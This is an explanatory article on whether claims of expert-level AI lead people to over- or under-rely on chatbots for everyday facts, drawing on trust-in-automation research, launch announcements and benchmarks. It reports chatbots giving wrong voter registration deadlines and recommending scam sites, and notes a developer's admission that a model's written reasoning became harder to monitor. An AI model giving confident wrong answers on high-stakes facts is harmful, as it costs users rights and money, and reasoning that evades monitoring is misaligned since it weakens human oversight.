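# How claims of expert-level AI affect public reliance on chatbots for everyday facts

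## What it means to rely on AI well for everyday facts

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language using large language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text. Their developers advertise them mainly through capability claims, public statements about how well an AI performs, usually on difficult tasks such as professional exams or open research problems. People also ask these chatbots many everyday questions, including some where a wrong answer could do harm. Whether capability claims change how people use the everyday answers is a question about trust in machines, which psychologists and engineers had studied for decades before these chatbots appeared.

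Suppose a man who has just moved to another state asks a chatbot for the voter registration deadline. It gives him a date, which he writes in his calendar. When he sits down with the form the day before, he finds that registration closed a week ago. Chatbots have made this kind of mistake in tests. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven chatbots on behalf of a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In one example, from Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones. Real voters do get election dates from chatbots, and election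 officials were already grappling with this in July, according to ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026).

An everyday high-stakes question is one that an official page or a professional could answer briefly, but where a wrong answer would harm someone's health or lose them money or a legal right. Examples include questions about a registration deadline, the income limit for a tax credit and the largest safe daily dose of a common painkiller. Trivia questions are just as short, but a wrong answer has no such consequences. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six factual questions with a chatbot's help, including which man-eating animal has killed the most people (the Champawat tigress). The reward was ten pence a question, so a mistake cost a participant about ten pence.

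Mistakes in expert work can be serious too, but the job usually includes some test of the output. A programmer runs the code, and a mathematician checks the proof line by line. People do skip the test. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions the lawyers who filed a brief with six court cases that an AI had made up. Still, a lawyer knows what a citation is for and where to look it up. The man with the registration form has only a date, and the 5th looks as plausible as the 19th. Facts like his also depend on where the asker lives, and they go out of date. Even one of Yazan and colleagues' trivia answers changed soon after the experiment ended, when Guyana replaced Suriname in their sources as the country with the most forest per person.

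### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that the AI will answer correctly, while reliance is acting on its answer, whatever the person believes about it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automatic systems, similarly treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, with other factors affecting whether one leads to the other. For example, an operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on. A chatbot user on a bus may doubt the date it gave her but use it anyway because the official site will not load on her phone. Another user may believe the date but still visit the official site because the form is there. Ibrahim and colleagues accordingly describe the relation between trust and reliance as non-linear. Whether people rely on a model also depends on how likely they think they are to be right on their own and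 what they stand to gain or lose.

Surveys and chat transcripts each give only partial evidence of whether people rely on AI well. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, asked 115 students at the University of Edinburgh to rate their trust in ChatGPT on a five-point scale. Frequent users averaged 3.43 and infrequent users 2.85, but these ratings don't measure how often students acted on wrong answers. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analyzed 489,283 chat exchanges and could see whether a user questioned an answer in the next message, but mostly not what the user believed or did afterward. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on AI when they should.

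### Misuse, disuse and calibration

Before chatbots, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called excessive reliance on automation misuse, and neglect of it disuse. Lee and See give examples of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley noted that disuse commonly starts with false alarms, because people stop heeding an alarm that keeps going off for no reason. Similarly, someone who once caught a chatbot in a silly mistake may dismiss its good answers. Parasuraman and Riley also held designers and managers responsible for some failures of reliance, and used the term abuse for automating a job without regard for the people who must work with the result.

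For chatbots, the corresponding terms are over-reliance, which means accepting wrong answers, and under-reliance, which means rejecting right ones. Yazan and colleagues report both in an experiment where the chatbot was wrong half the time by design and participants could search the web with one click. Some participants never questioned the chatbot, while others checked everything because they mistakenly assumed the questions were too difficult for it. Yazan and colleagues class the constant checkers as under-relying, which seems harsh, because checking an answer is not the same as rejecting it and is sensible when a chatbot is wrong half the time.

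Calibration is how closely people's trust in an AI, or reliance on it, for a kind of question matches how often it answers such questions correctly. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, express this as a comparison between the probability that the machine succeeds at a task and the user's estimate of that probability. The user over-trusts the machine if the estimate is too high and under-trusts it if the estimate is too low.

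The words "for a kind of question" matter because an AI can be more accurate on some kinds than on others. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that follows the abilities of a system's separate functions rather than the system as a whole. Suppose an AI answers 80 geography questions, all correctly, and 20 questions about local deadlines, 10 of them correctly. Its overall score is 90%. A user who expects it to be right nine times in ten on everything is correct about its overall accuracy but overestimates its accuracy on deadlines by 40 percentage points.

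Hoff and Bashir (2015) proposed a three-layer model of trust, summarised by Okamura and Yamada, that helps explain where the user's estimate comes from. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, and *Trust in automated vehicles* lists age, culture and personality among the influences on it. Situational trust depends on the moment, such as how confident the person feels about the task. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system and forms partly before the first use and partly during use. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* describes learned trust as drawing on a system's reputation as well as first-hand experience. Capability claims, if they matter, should therefore matter mostly before use.

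Some old evidence suggests that hearsay can change behaviour. People respond more slowly to warnings from a system that gives false alarms, but in a 1995 experiment cited by Lee and See, gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the slowdown. Bouyzourn and Birch's survey of students gives mixed evidence. ChatGPT's perceived expertise, which is what capability claims are about, predicted how much the students trusted it, but its reputation did not. An experiment on alarms and a survey at one university are thin support for any conclusion about chatbots and the general public.

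### A hundred questions

If an AI answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, a hasty user might accept 87 of the 90 right answers and 9 of the 10 wrong ones. Under-reliance is 3 out of 90, or about 3%, and over-reliance is 9 out of 10, or 90%. A wary user might accept 80 of the right answers and only 2 of the wrong ones, which raises under-reliance to about 11% but lowers over-reliance to 20%.

| | Hasty user | Wary user |
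|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 90 | 87 | 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Under-reliance | 3% | 11% |
| Over-reliance | 90% | 20% |
| Final score if rejecting means picking the opposite answer | 88 | 88 |
| Final score if rejecting means opening the official page | 91 | 98 |

The final score depends on what happens after a rejection. In a yes-or-no task, rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the other one, so every rejected right answer becomes a mistake. Both users then finish with 88 correct. Judged by that score alone, they seem equally good at using the AI, although the hasty user catches one of its ten errors and the wary user catches eight. Both would have scored slightly higher, at 90, by accepting every answer. If users instead check the official page after each rejection, the wary user scores 98 and the hasty user 91.

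Wrong answers are a tenth of the total, so how people respond to them has little effect on the average. Researchers have often reported the average anyway. Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of the 22 studies they reviewed measured the accuracy of final decisions and 8 measured how often people agreed with the AI. Neither measure separates accepting wrong answers from rejecting right ones. Twenty of the studies also had people give their own answer before seeing the AI's, to see who switched. A person who asks for a registration deadline usually has no first answer to switch from, so these results apply only loosely to everyday facts.

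Over-reliance of 90% is not automatically foolish, either, because checking takes time. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of checking. If a check always finds the error, checking pays when

p × L > c

Suppose checking the official page takes five minutes, which the user values at $2, and one AI answer in ten is wrong (in the voting test that Bot Mutiny describes, it was closer to one in seven). Checking is then worthwhile whenever a wrong answer would cost the user more than $20. A wasted trip to a closed café probably costs less than that. For a tax deadline with a $300 penalty, the expected loss from not checking is $30, fifteen times the cost of checking. Even if the AI were 99% accurate, the expected loss would be $3, which is still more than the $2 check. The AI would have to be right more than 99.3% of the time before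 skipping the check made sense.

People seem to make a rough version of this calculation. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people over-rely on AI less when a mistake would matter, such as sending an unprofessional email to a boss, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. But users have to guess p. If a capability claim affects how much people check, it most likely does so by changing that guess, since it doesn't change the penalty for a late tax return or the time it takes to open a web page.

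### Facts looked up once

Such guesses improve with feedback, but people get very little of it on everyday facts. The man with the registration form found out, but too late to do anything about it. A woman who reads a chatbot answer that wrongly puts her income above the limit for a tax credit never applies, and nobody writes to correct her. Over the years she may collect dozens of answers that nothing contradicted, and it would be natural for her to count them all as right.

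Okamura and Yamada describe a trap in which people adjust their trust only in response to new evidence, but get no new evidence until they change what they do. In their experiment, 116 people inspected roads for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, participants could inspect the road themselves or leave it to the drone, which was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad. A gauge on the screen always showed the drone's current reliability. Participants who saw only the gauge kept relying on the drone after the weather turned bad. Those who also got a simple cue when they over-trusted it, such as a warning sign, did change their choices. All participants had up to 30 checkpoints and saw a result whenever they used the drone, whereas a voter may look up a registration deadline only once per move and so has far fewer chances to learn.

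Using a system repeatedly doesn't guarantee that people will judge its accuracy correctly. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had people review the output of systems whose accuracy never changed. Participants who reviewed objects detected in photographs thought the system was getting worse, while those who reviewed how texts were sorted by topic thought it was getting better.

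With so little to learn from, users probably rely more on what they believed before they asked and on their experience with other questions. Someone whose chatbot fixed a spreadsheet may assume it can also find a date. In current AI, the connection between two such abilities can be weak. A jagged capability profile is a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that human ideas of difficulty do not predict. An AI with this profile may solve a problem that defeats most specialists and then get a county's registration deadline wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that the generality of language models can foster an "illusion of universal competence". The illusion should come most easily to people prone to human projection, the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for an AI.

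## What companies say about expert-level performance

Companies that sell chatbots make large claims about them in public, so people can come to believe that a chatbot is good at everything without testing it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made one of the best-known claims when it launched its GPT-5 model on August 7, 2025.

### The GPT-5 launch

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told journalists the day before GPT-5 launched that it "really feels like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*). He compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student, the BBC reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. A month earlier, Elon Musk had called the latest version of his chatbot, Grok, "better than PhD level in everything".

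Altman was describing an impression. OpenAI also published test results, including one on tasks from more than 40 occupations, but Goldman reports only that GPT-5 did better on it than OpenAI's other models. That comparison with older software doesn't show how GPT-5 would do against people with doctorates. OpenAI also billed the new system as giving "the best answer, every time".

The Star's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 met with mixed reviews, confusion in first day* reports that within 24 hours, users complained that GPT-5 made things up and got simple math and spelling wrong. Others posted its geography mistakes. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* partly explains why. The name GPT-5 covered a fast model and slower "reasoning" models, which spend extra computing time before they answer. An automatic switch chose between them, but it broke for part of a day, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem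 "way dumber". Even when the switch worked, the fast model was a much smaller advance than the reasoning models. Altman had promised PhD-level intelligence to free users too, but a free user who typed a quick question could easily get the fast model's answer.

The posts show that GPT-5 made such mistakes but not how often, because people are more likely to share a botched map, which is funny, than a correct one. Some long-standing critics of the technology took the disappointment as proof that they had been right about its limits, but thirteen months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can do research calculations that take a leading physicist a day.

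### Comparisons with experts

The GPT-5 launch mixed comparisons between AI and human experts, benchmark or exam scores, claims about research achievements, and promises about the product. The amount of testing behind these claims varies widely.

A later model, GPT-5.2, was tested on GDPval, a benchmark in which judges compare an AI's work with that of industry specialists on tasks from 44 occupations. They rated GPT-5.2 Thinking, the reasoning version, as better or equally good in 70.9% of comparisons, according to DQ India's *OpenAI launches GPT 5.2 with advanced research capabilities*. One of two reports can win a comparison even if both contain mistakes. The tasks were also well specified, unlike much professional work, and the judges still preferred the specialist in 29.1% of cases. A hurried reader could easily miss these limits and take 70.9% for the share of answers that were right,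 or conclude that the model can do a specialist's whole job.

The expert comparison closest to everyday questions is about health. For *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI asked physicians to write answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared these answers with those of several models, reviewing 3,500 responses for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and clear communication. OpenAI reports that the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the physicians'.

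This claim is much better than Altman's because it specifies a task, a comparison group and a model. Someone might still read it as "ChatGPT is better than my doctor", although the physicians in the test were replying to text and had no patient to examine. The ratings also don't show how many answers contained a harmful mistake.

OpenAI adds that the share of health responses its monitoring flagged for a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. It does not give the starting rate, which a person checking a drug dose would want to know. The share could have fallen from 10% to 2.9%, for example, or from 1% to 0.29%.

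### Benchmark and exam scores

Scores depend on the test setting, even though they look more exact than comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently an AI learns its way around unfamiliar environments. According to the notes below the tables, these are the highest scores obtained, and OpenAI ran its models in a research setting or through its interface for programmers. Results may differ slightly in ChatGPT, which uses different instructions and tools. The scores for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, the main comparison, come from a version slightly different from the one in ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

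The tables that report the 97.6% score also show that Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests office-style computer work. A reader who sees only the 97.6% might wrongly expect about two mistakes in a hundred answers of any kind.

OpenAI's forum announcement, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, calls the model "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world" ("aligned" roughly means that it does what people intend). Whether it was the most intelligent depends on the test. In OpenAI's own table, Astra scores 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one number. Three Claude models from Anthropic, a competitor, score higher, the best of them 65.7.

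### Research achievements

Claims about research have become much stronger. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) reports that the new models solved two open problems in black hole physics. It also reports that they took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with two new results on the gaps between prime numbers.

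These are real achievements, but a list of successes doesn't show how many problems the models failed to solve. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate on 50 unpublished problems collected from working physicists. A world expert could solve most of them in about a day or less, while a specialist in a neighbouring field would need much longer. One problem concerns a type of black hole. The solver has to find a paper with a similar calculation in five dimensions, rework its equations for four, and solve them numerically without errors at the end points. One of the *TheoPhysEval* authors needed about a day.

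GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 problems right, at an average cost of $2.33 each. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash got 34, and two models that anyone can download got 27 and 21. The graders at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when the experts looked again, they found that the mistakes were in their own solutions. Without web search, Astra still got 46. Each model attempted the problems only once in each condition, so the percentages are a little uncertain. If the 50 problems were a random sample of such work, a score of 49 would be compatible with a long-run success rate between about 89% and almost 100%.

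A company that says its AI matches experts at calculations of this kind is therefore telling the truth. But Chandra and colleagues caution that their problems apply known techniques to extend a known result, and that in their experience current AI is still poor at choosing interesting problems or switching to a better one halfway.

The conditions were also very different from everyday use, where someone asking about a registration deadline on their phone wants an answer in seconds. Astra had up to eight hours for most problems. It ran at its highest reasoning setting inside Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers, where it could search the literature and write and run its own code.

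Some of the weaker models' mistakes resemble those chatbots make on everyday facts. Gemini 3.8 Flash and one of the downloadable models got the black hole problem wrong because they used the five-dimensional formulas without changing them. A chatbot makes the same sort of mistake when it gives last year's income limit for a tax credit as this year's, because it is using a real source that applies to a different case.

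A model's success on research problems also doesn't show how well it will do on easier ones in the same subject. On *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university-level problems whose results now include newer models, GPT-6 Astra scores 90.4%, with results ranging from 80.4% in optics to 94.1% in atomic physics. Chandra and colleagues cite evidence that grading errors affect some physics benchmarks, so such errors may explain some of the gap between the 98% and the 90.4%.

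### Product promises

Product promises are the company claims most relevant to everyday use, and usually the least tested. "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you," OpenAI wrote in its forum announcement, then cited AutomationBench, on which Astra scored 41.4%. That was the best result in OpenAI's table, but it is far short of "anything". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the tasks OpenAI says Astra can do include filling out a draft tax return from a W-2, the form on which US employers report a worker's wages. Being able to fill out a draft doesn't show how often the draft is right, but someone with a tax question could reasonably conclude from OpenAI's claim that Astra knows the tax rules.

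By November 2026 developers were advertising some models for hard problems and others for everyday use. Google opened its top model to consumers in October, presenting it as "Built to solve your hardest problems" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Two weeks earlier only a small group of cybersecurity partners had access (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). On November 12 Google followed with a cheaper and faster model, which it recommends for "everyday tasks" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*). Five days later OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* made the same division, with Astra "for your hardest projects" and Sol "for everyday work".

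The word "everyday" could mislead people here. Google's announcement is mainly about agentic workflows, in which an AI carries out several steps on its own. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that OpenAI pitches Sol for jobs ranging from writing to multi-step assignments. Most people would call looking up a county's voting deadline an everyday task, but it's not clear that either company had such tasks in mind.

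At the GPT-6.2 launch, OpenAI also claimed to have the best model in the world, this time "for scientists". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports the evidence, including a score on Terminal-Bench-Science 9 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI had earlier reported 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra on that test, so the new score should be about 74%, which would mean the model still fails about a quarter of the benchmark.

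Developers do admit weaknesses, though often not ones that would help someone decide whether to check a date. OpenAI said at the GPT-6 launch that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that it took the decline seriously. After early testers of GPT-6.2 complained of unproductive loops, abandoned assignments and confusing summaries, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux acknowledged that ease of use still needed work. He also said the company had changed the models substantially in the three or four days before launch, so some reviewers had probably judged versions that the public never got.

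### The health launches

OpenAI's health announcements are more useful to such a person because they contain both claims of expertise and warnings. On January 7, 2026, the company introduced ChatGPT Health, a separate space in the app where people could connect their medical records, and opened a waitlist for it. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) says that more than 260 physicians had given feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times in two years. It describes the result as "support that people can trust", but also says the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

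Futurism's description of that caveat as "ludicrously self-defeating" seems too strong, because explaining a lab result or listing questions for an appointment is useful and is not a diagnosis. But users have to work out for themselves when a question becomes one about diagnosis or treatment. A parent who asks how much of a fever medicine to give a child is asking about treatment, but probably thinks of it as one of the "everyday questions" that OpenAI says the product helps with.

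The physician numbers, which are also easy to misread, describe how OpenAI developed and tested its models. The physicians reviewed example responses and wrote the standards for grading them, but no physician checks the answers individual users get. A large number of reviews is a good sign of effort, but only test results can show whether it improved the models' answers.

On July 23 OpenAI opened the feature to adults in the US on free and paid plans. It had already dropped the requirement to visit a separate space, because over 70% of health conversations among people with early access took place outside it. Free users get GPT-5.5 Instant, and paying users get GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company calls its "strongest model yet for health". There is also good evidence for the free model, since it is the one whose answers the panel of physicians preferred.

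OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) also states limits more directly than the January announcement. It says that ChatGPT "can still make mistakes" and encourages people to verify important information. The most practical warning is in the instructions for connecting records, which say that a medication may stay on the list after the patient has stopped taking it and tell users to check important details against the original source. eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* notes that the company is facing lawsuits over medical advice from ChatGPT.

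### Who gets the models and who hears the claims

A claim can be true of a model that the person who hears it never uses. OpenAI's launches show how much this varies.

| Model | Claim | Who could use it in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Like a "PhD-level expert in any topic" | Everyone, including free users |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Equal to or better than specialists in 70.9% of comparisons | Paying users first |
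| GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | Health answers rated above physicians' answers | Everyone, including free users |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | "Most intelligent" model in the world | Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Best model in the world for scientists | Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers, in ChatGPT Work and Codex |

OpenAI announced on its forum that GPT-6 Astra was "rolling out in phases to everyone", but the launch page listed only paid plans. A Free plan user who heard about the "most intelligent" model and then opened ChatGPT would have been using a different one.

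Most people who hear about a launch probably do so through the press, which shortens the claims. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. When asked whether Astra marked its arrival, he said only, "I think it might be about this model", and left users to decide. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", which Axios put in its headline, though its article adds that it remains to be seen how well Astra handles advanced tasks in the real world without critical errors. The headline of Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* ends with a similar phrase, "Now in the AGI era".

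Other outlets also repeated the most quotable phrases. NDTV (2026) repeated "the world's most intelligent", attributing it to OpenAI. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* opened its headline about Anthropic's new models with a comparison to a senior human colleague. The strongest phrases in the OpenAI stories came from OpenAI, so it would be unfair to blame the press for exaggerating. The main detail the coverage left out was which task and which model a claim referred to.

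The broadest evidence on what the public can read and watch comes from *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 21,773 English-language items about language models and health from December 2022 to December 2024. These included news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos, and Reddit posts. The tone was generally positive and became more so over time. There was little discussion of risks, particularly on TikTok and Reddit, and few items explained that these models generate text instead of retrieving it. The study covers only health and ends before any of the launches described here. It also doesn't measure how many people saw or believed the items.

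Figures for product use are much larger but don't answer that question either. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when GPT-5 came out, and by July 2026 OpenAI was counting more than 300 million people a week who asked ChatGPT about health. It is unknown how many of them had heard the words "PhD-level". Many could have started using ChatGPT because a friend did, without ever reading a launch announcement or news coverage of one. A survey asking ordinary users which of these claims they remembered, and which model they thought they were using, would be a better measure of the claims' reach than any of these totals.

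## Four views of what these claims do to public reliance

Suppose a woman hears on the news that an AI has solved an open problem in physics, and a week later she asks a chatbot for the income limit on a tax credit. The news story may lead her to trust the figure too much, or it may make no difference. It may help her by getting her to use a tool she had been avoiding. Or it may eventually lower her trust, once she catches the chatbot in a silly mistake. Each view has supporters, but few of them write directly about capability claims, and some of the arguments come from related subjects such as news reading and online search.

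### Claims of expertise cause over-reliance

One worry is that people judge chatbots the way they judge one another. Someone who can do hard tasks can usually do easy ones, so when companies advertise that AI can do hard tasks, people expect its answers to easy questions to be right and check them less. But AI can do some hard tasks and still fail at easier ones, so some of those answers are wrong, and people act on them.

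Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, model the first step mathematically. They assume people judge an AI much as an examiner judges pupils, expecting able pupils to do better than weak ones on every question and everyone to do worse on harder questions. Success on a hard question is then strong evidence of ability, because weak pupils rarely manage it, and failure on an easy question is strong evidence of weakness, because able pupils rarely get those wrong.

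In an example with invented numbers, the woman with the tax question starts out thinking that the AI is equally likely to be able or weak. She expects an able AI to get 70% of hard questions and 99% of easy ones right, and a weak AI to get 5% and 80% right. An able AI is therefore 14 times as likely as a weak one to answer a hard question correctly, so one news story reporting that the AI did so raises her probability that it is able from 1/2 to 14/15.

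| What she has seen | Chance that the AI is able | Expected accuracy on easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 89.5% |
| A hard success | 93% | 97.7% |
| An easy mistake | 5% | 80.9% |
| A hard success, then an easy mistake | 41% | 87.8% |

If opening the official page takes $2 worth of her time, she should at first check it whenever a mistake would cost more than about $19. The news raises that threshold to about $88. She would still check a deadline with a $300 penalty, so a claim that works this way does harm when the stakes are moderate, or to people who never weigh the stakes.

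Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) point out in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* that a better AI can serve people worse. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. A stronger model can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Users of the arithmetic model learn its limits and ask it only for arithmetic, so every answer they get is right. Users of the stronger model may conclude that it can do all mathematics. If they then ask equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, a third of the answers they get are wrong.

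A claim about AI can mislead people without being false. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) coins the word "glosslighting" for using a familiar term in a narrow technical sense while benefiting from the broader sense that most people hear. For instance, "reasoning" can mean only that a model writes out intermediate text before its answer, and a company can say it meant only this when someone objects. Glosslighting, as the paper defines it, requires a foreseeable misreading but no intent to deceive. "PhD-level" seems to fit, since it can refer to scores on a set of exam questions or to a generally brilliant adviser.

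Other writers hold looser versions of the view. Stokel-Walker (2026) argues in *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* that people's trust in AI's capabilities makes its basic problems worse, and quotes Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, on the danger of its "blind spots". Tech Policy Press's *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* calls intuitions about human knowledge "actively unhelpful" for judging how reliable chatbots are.

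The argument depends most on people judging an AI's ability in one subject by its ability in another. Nobody expects a physicist to know a county's voter registration deadline by heart, though people would expect her to be able to look it up. Vafa and colleagues themselves suggest that someone who sees an AI answer college physics questions may expect it to manage elementary maths but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. The same may be true of its knowledge of voting deadlines. However, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) concludes that people expect an AI's different abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that they don't. Evidence that news of a research success made people more confident in an AI's school maths, but not in its answers about dates and tax limits, would count heavily against the argument.

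### Convenience matters more than claims

Reliance on chatbots has many causes besides advertising. People ask a chatbot because it is quick, believe the answer because it reads well and cites names they know, and come back because earlier answers seemed fine. If these causes explain most reliance, a claim that someone half remembers from the news can't add much to it.

Nick Hagar, a Northwestern University researcher who interviewed people who use AI for news, says they "know the answers they are getting are not perfect", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026). They keep asking because a quick, condensed answer is worth the occasional mistake. If that is right, correcting inflated beliefs about AI's accuracy would change little, because these users don't hold them. Some also trusted an answer because they trusted the source it cited, such as CNN, often without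 clicking the link.

The style of an answer may also matter more than the reputation of the model. S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State University says a chatbot's reply seems tailored to the person asking. He and Maggie Liao argue that conversation weakens people's usual suspicion that machines lack human intuition, even when the information is "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Mishra (2026), in *Honest Non-Signals*, similarly thinks that teaching people how models work addresses only half the problem, and that the other half is human habits such as finding fluent text more believable. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment in which several participants thought a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

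Another view is that reliance grows with experience. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of specialists, worries that generative AI is so nearly accurate that people "lose their sense of suspicion over time". Simple arithmetic supports the worry. Someone who asks ten questions of a chatbot that is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting no wrong answers, compared with a 90% chance if the chatbot is right 99% of the time. Better chatbots could therefore make users less watchful even without marketing.

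The weak point in this view is the step from "other things affect reliance" to "claims don't." Convenience and reputation can both raise reliance, and Hagar, Sundar and Mishra mostly give reasons to think that convenience and style do. The closest to a direct argument that claims matter little comes from politics. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits, and that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain difficult. Messages about AI may meet the same resistance, although people probably accept "this product is clever" more easily than a new political opinion.

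The clearest evidence against the view would be that people accept more wrong answers from the same chatbot after hearing it described as an expert. Even if they didn't, a headline about expert-level AI could persuade someone to install a chatbot, which they then rely on because it is convenient. An experiment that gives everyone the same chatbot would miss this effect.

### People rely on chatbots too little

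Some writers worry more that people rely on chatbots too little. They think chatbots now give better answers than the sources people would otherwise use, but that many people still avoid chatbots or discount their answers. If they are right, a claim that raises trust may do more good than harm.

The philosopher Dan Williams makes the broadest case in his essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. He argues that social media moved power away from experts, whereas language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, he reasons that social media rewards division and negativity, while developers build language models to give accurate, balanced answers in line with expert opinion. But Williams is comparing chatbots with social media feeds, and a chatbot could be more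 reliable than a feed without being reliable enough for someone who needs a drug dose.

John Gruber argues from the history of the web in Daring Fireball's *Don’t Throw the Baby Out With the Generative AI Bullshit Bathwater* (2024). People in the 1990s objected to citing web pages because anyone could publish one and change it at any time. That was true, but people learned to use the web anyway. Gruber says that for a column about presidential pardons he would find ChatGPT a far better starting point than a web search. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, likewise told NPR in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that he now prefers to start with AI tools when looking for sources outside his field.

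Both men recommend starting with a chatbot, which is different from acting on whatever it replies. Caulfield also suggests asking it to look at the evidence again, because the second answer is usually better. A user who follows this advice relies on the chatbot to find the official page, then gets the date from that page.

Some critics doubt that chatbots are a good place to start. The linguist Emily Bender argues in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 that language models are bad for finding information because they only model how words are distributed in text and produce plausible-sounding sequences. That argument would also have wrongly predicted that they would fail at research mathematics, so it can't settle how accurate chatbots are. It is more useful as a warning that wrong answers look just like right ones. In *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying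 to Shop*, Landymore (2026) concedes that people can manipulate search engines too, but argues that chatbots present their responses as definitive and reveal little about how they reached them.

### The missing human baseline

People who think chatbots are underused complain that many studies counting chatbot errors have no human baseline, a measure of how well people do on the same questions without the AI. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that researchers should compare AI with existing search tools, which were never perfectly useful or neutral either.

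A chatbot's error rate can be a reason to use it or to avoid it, depending on what someone would use instead. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 answers in 100 wrong. Someone who would otherwise ask a neighbour who is wrong 30 times in 100 makes 20 fewer mistakes per 100 questions by switching to the chatbot. Someone who would otherwise read the official page, and misread it once in 100 times, makes 9 more.

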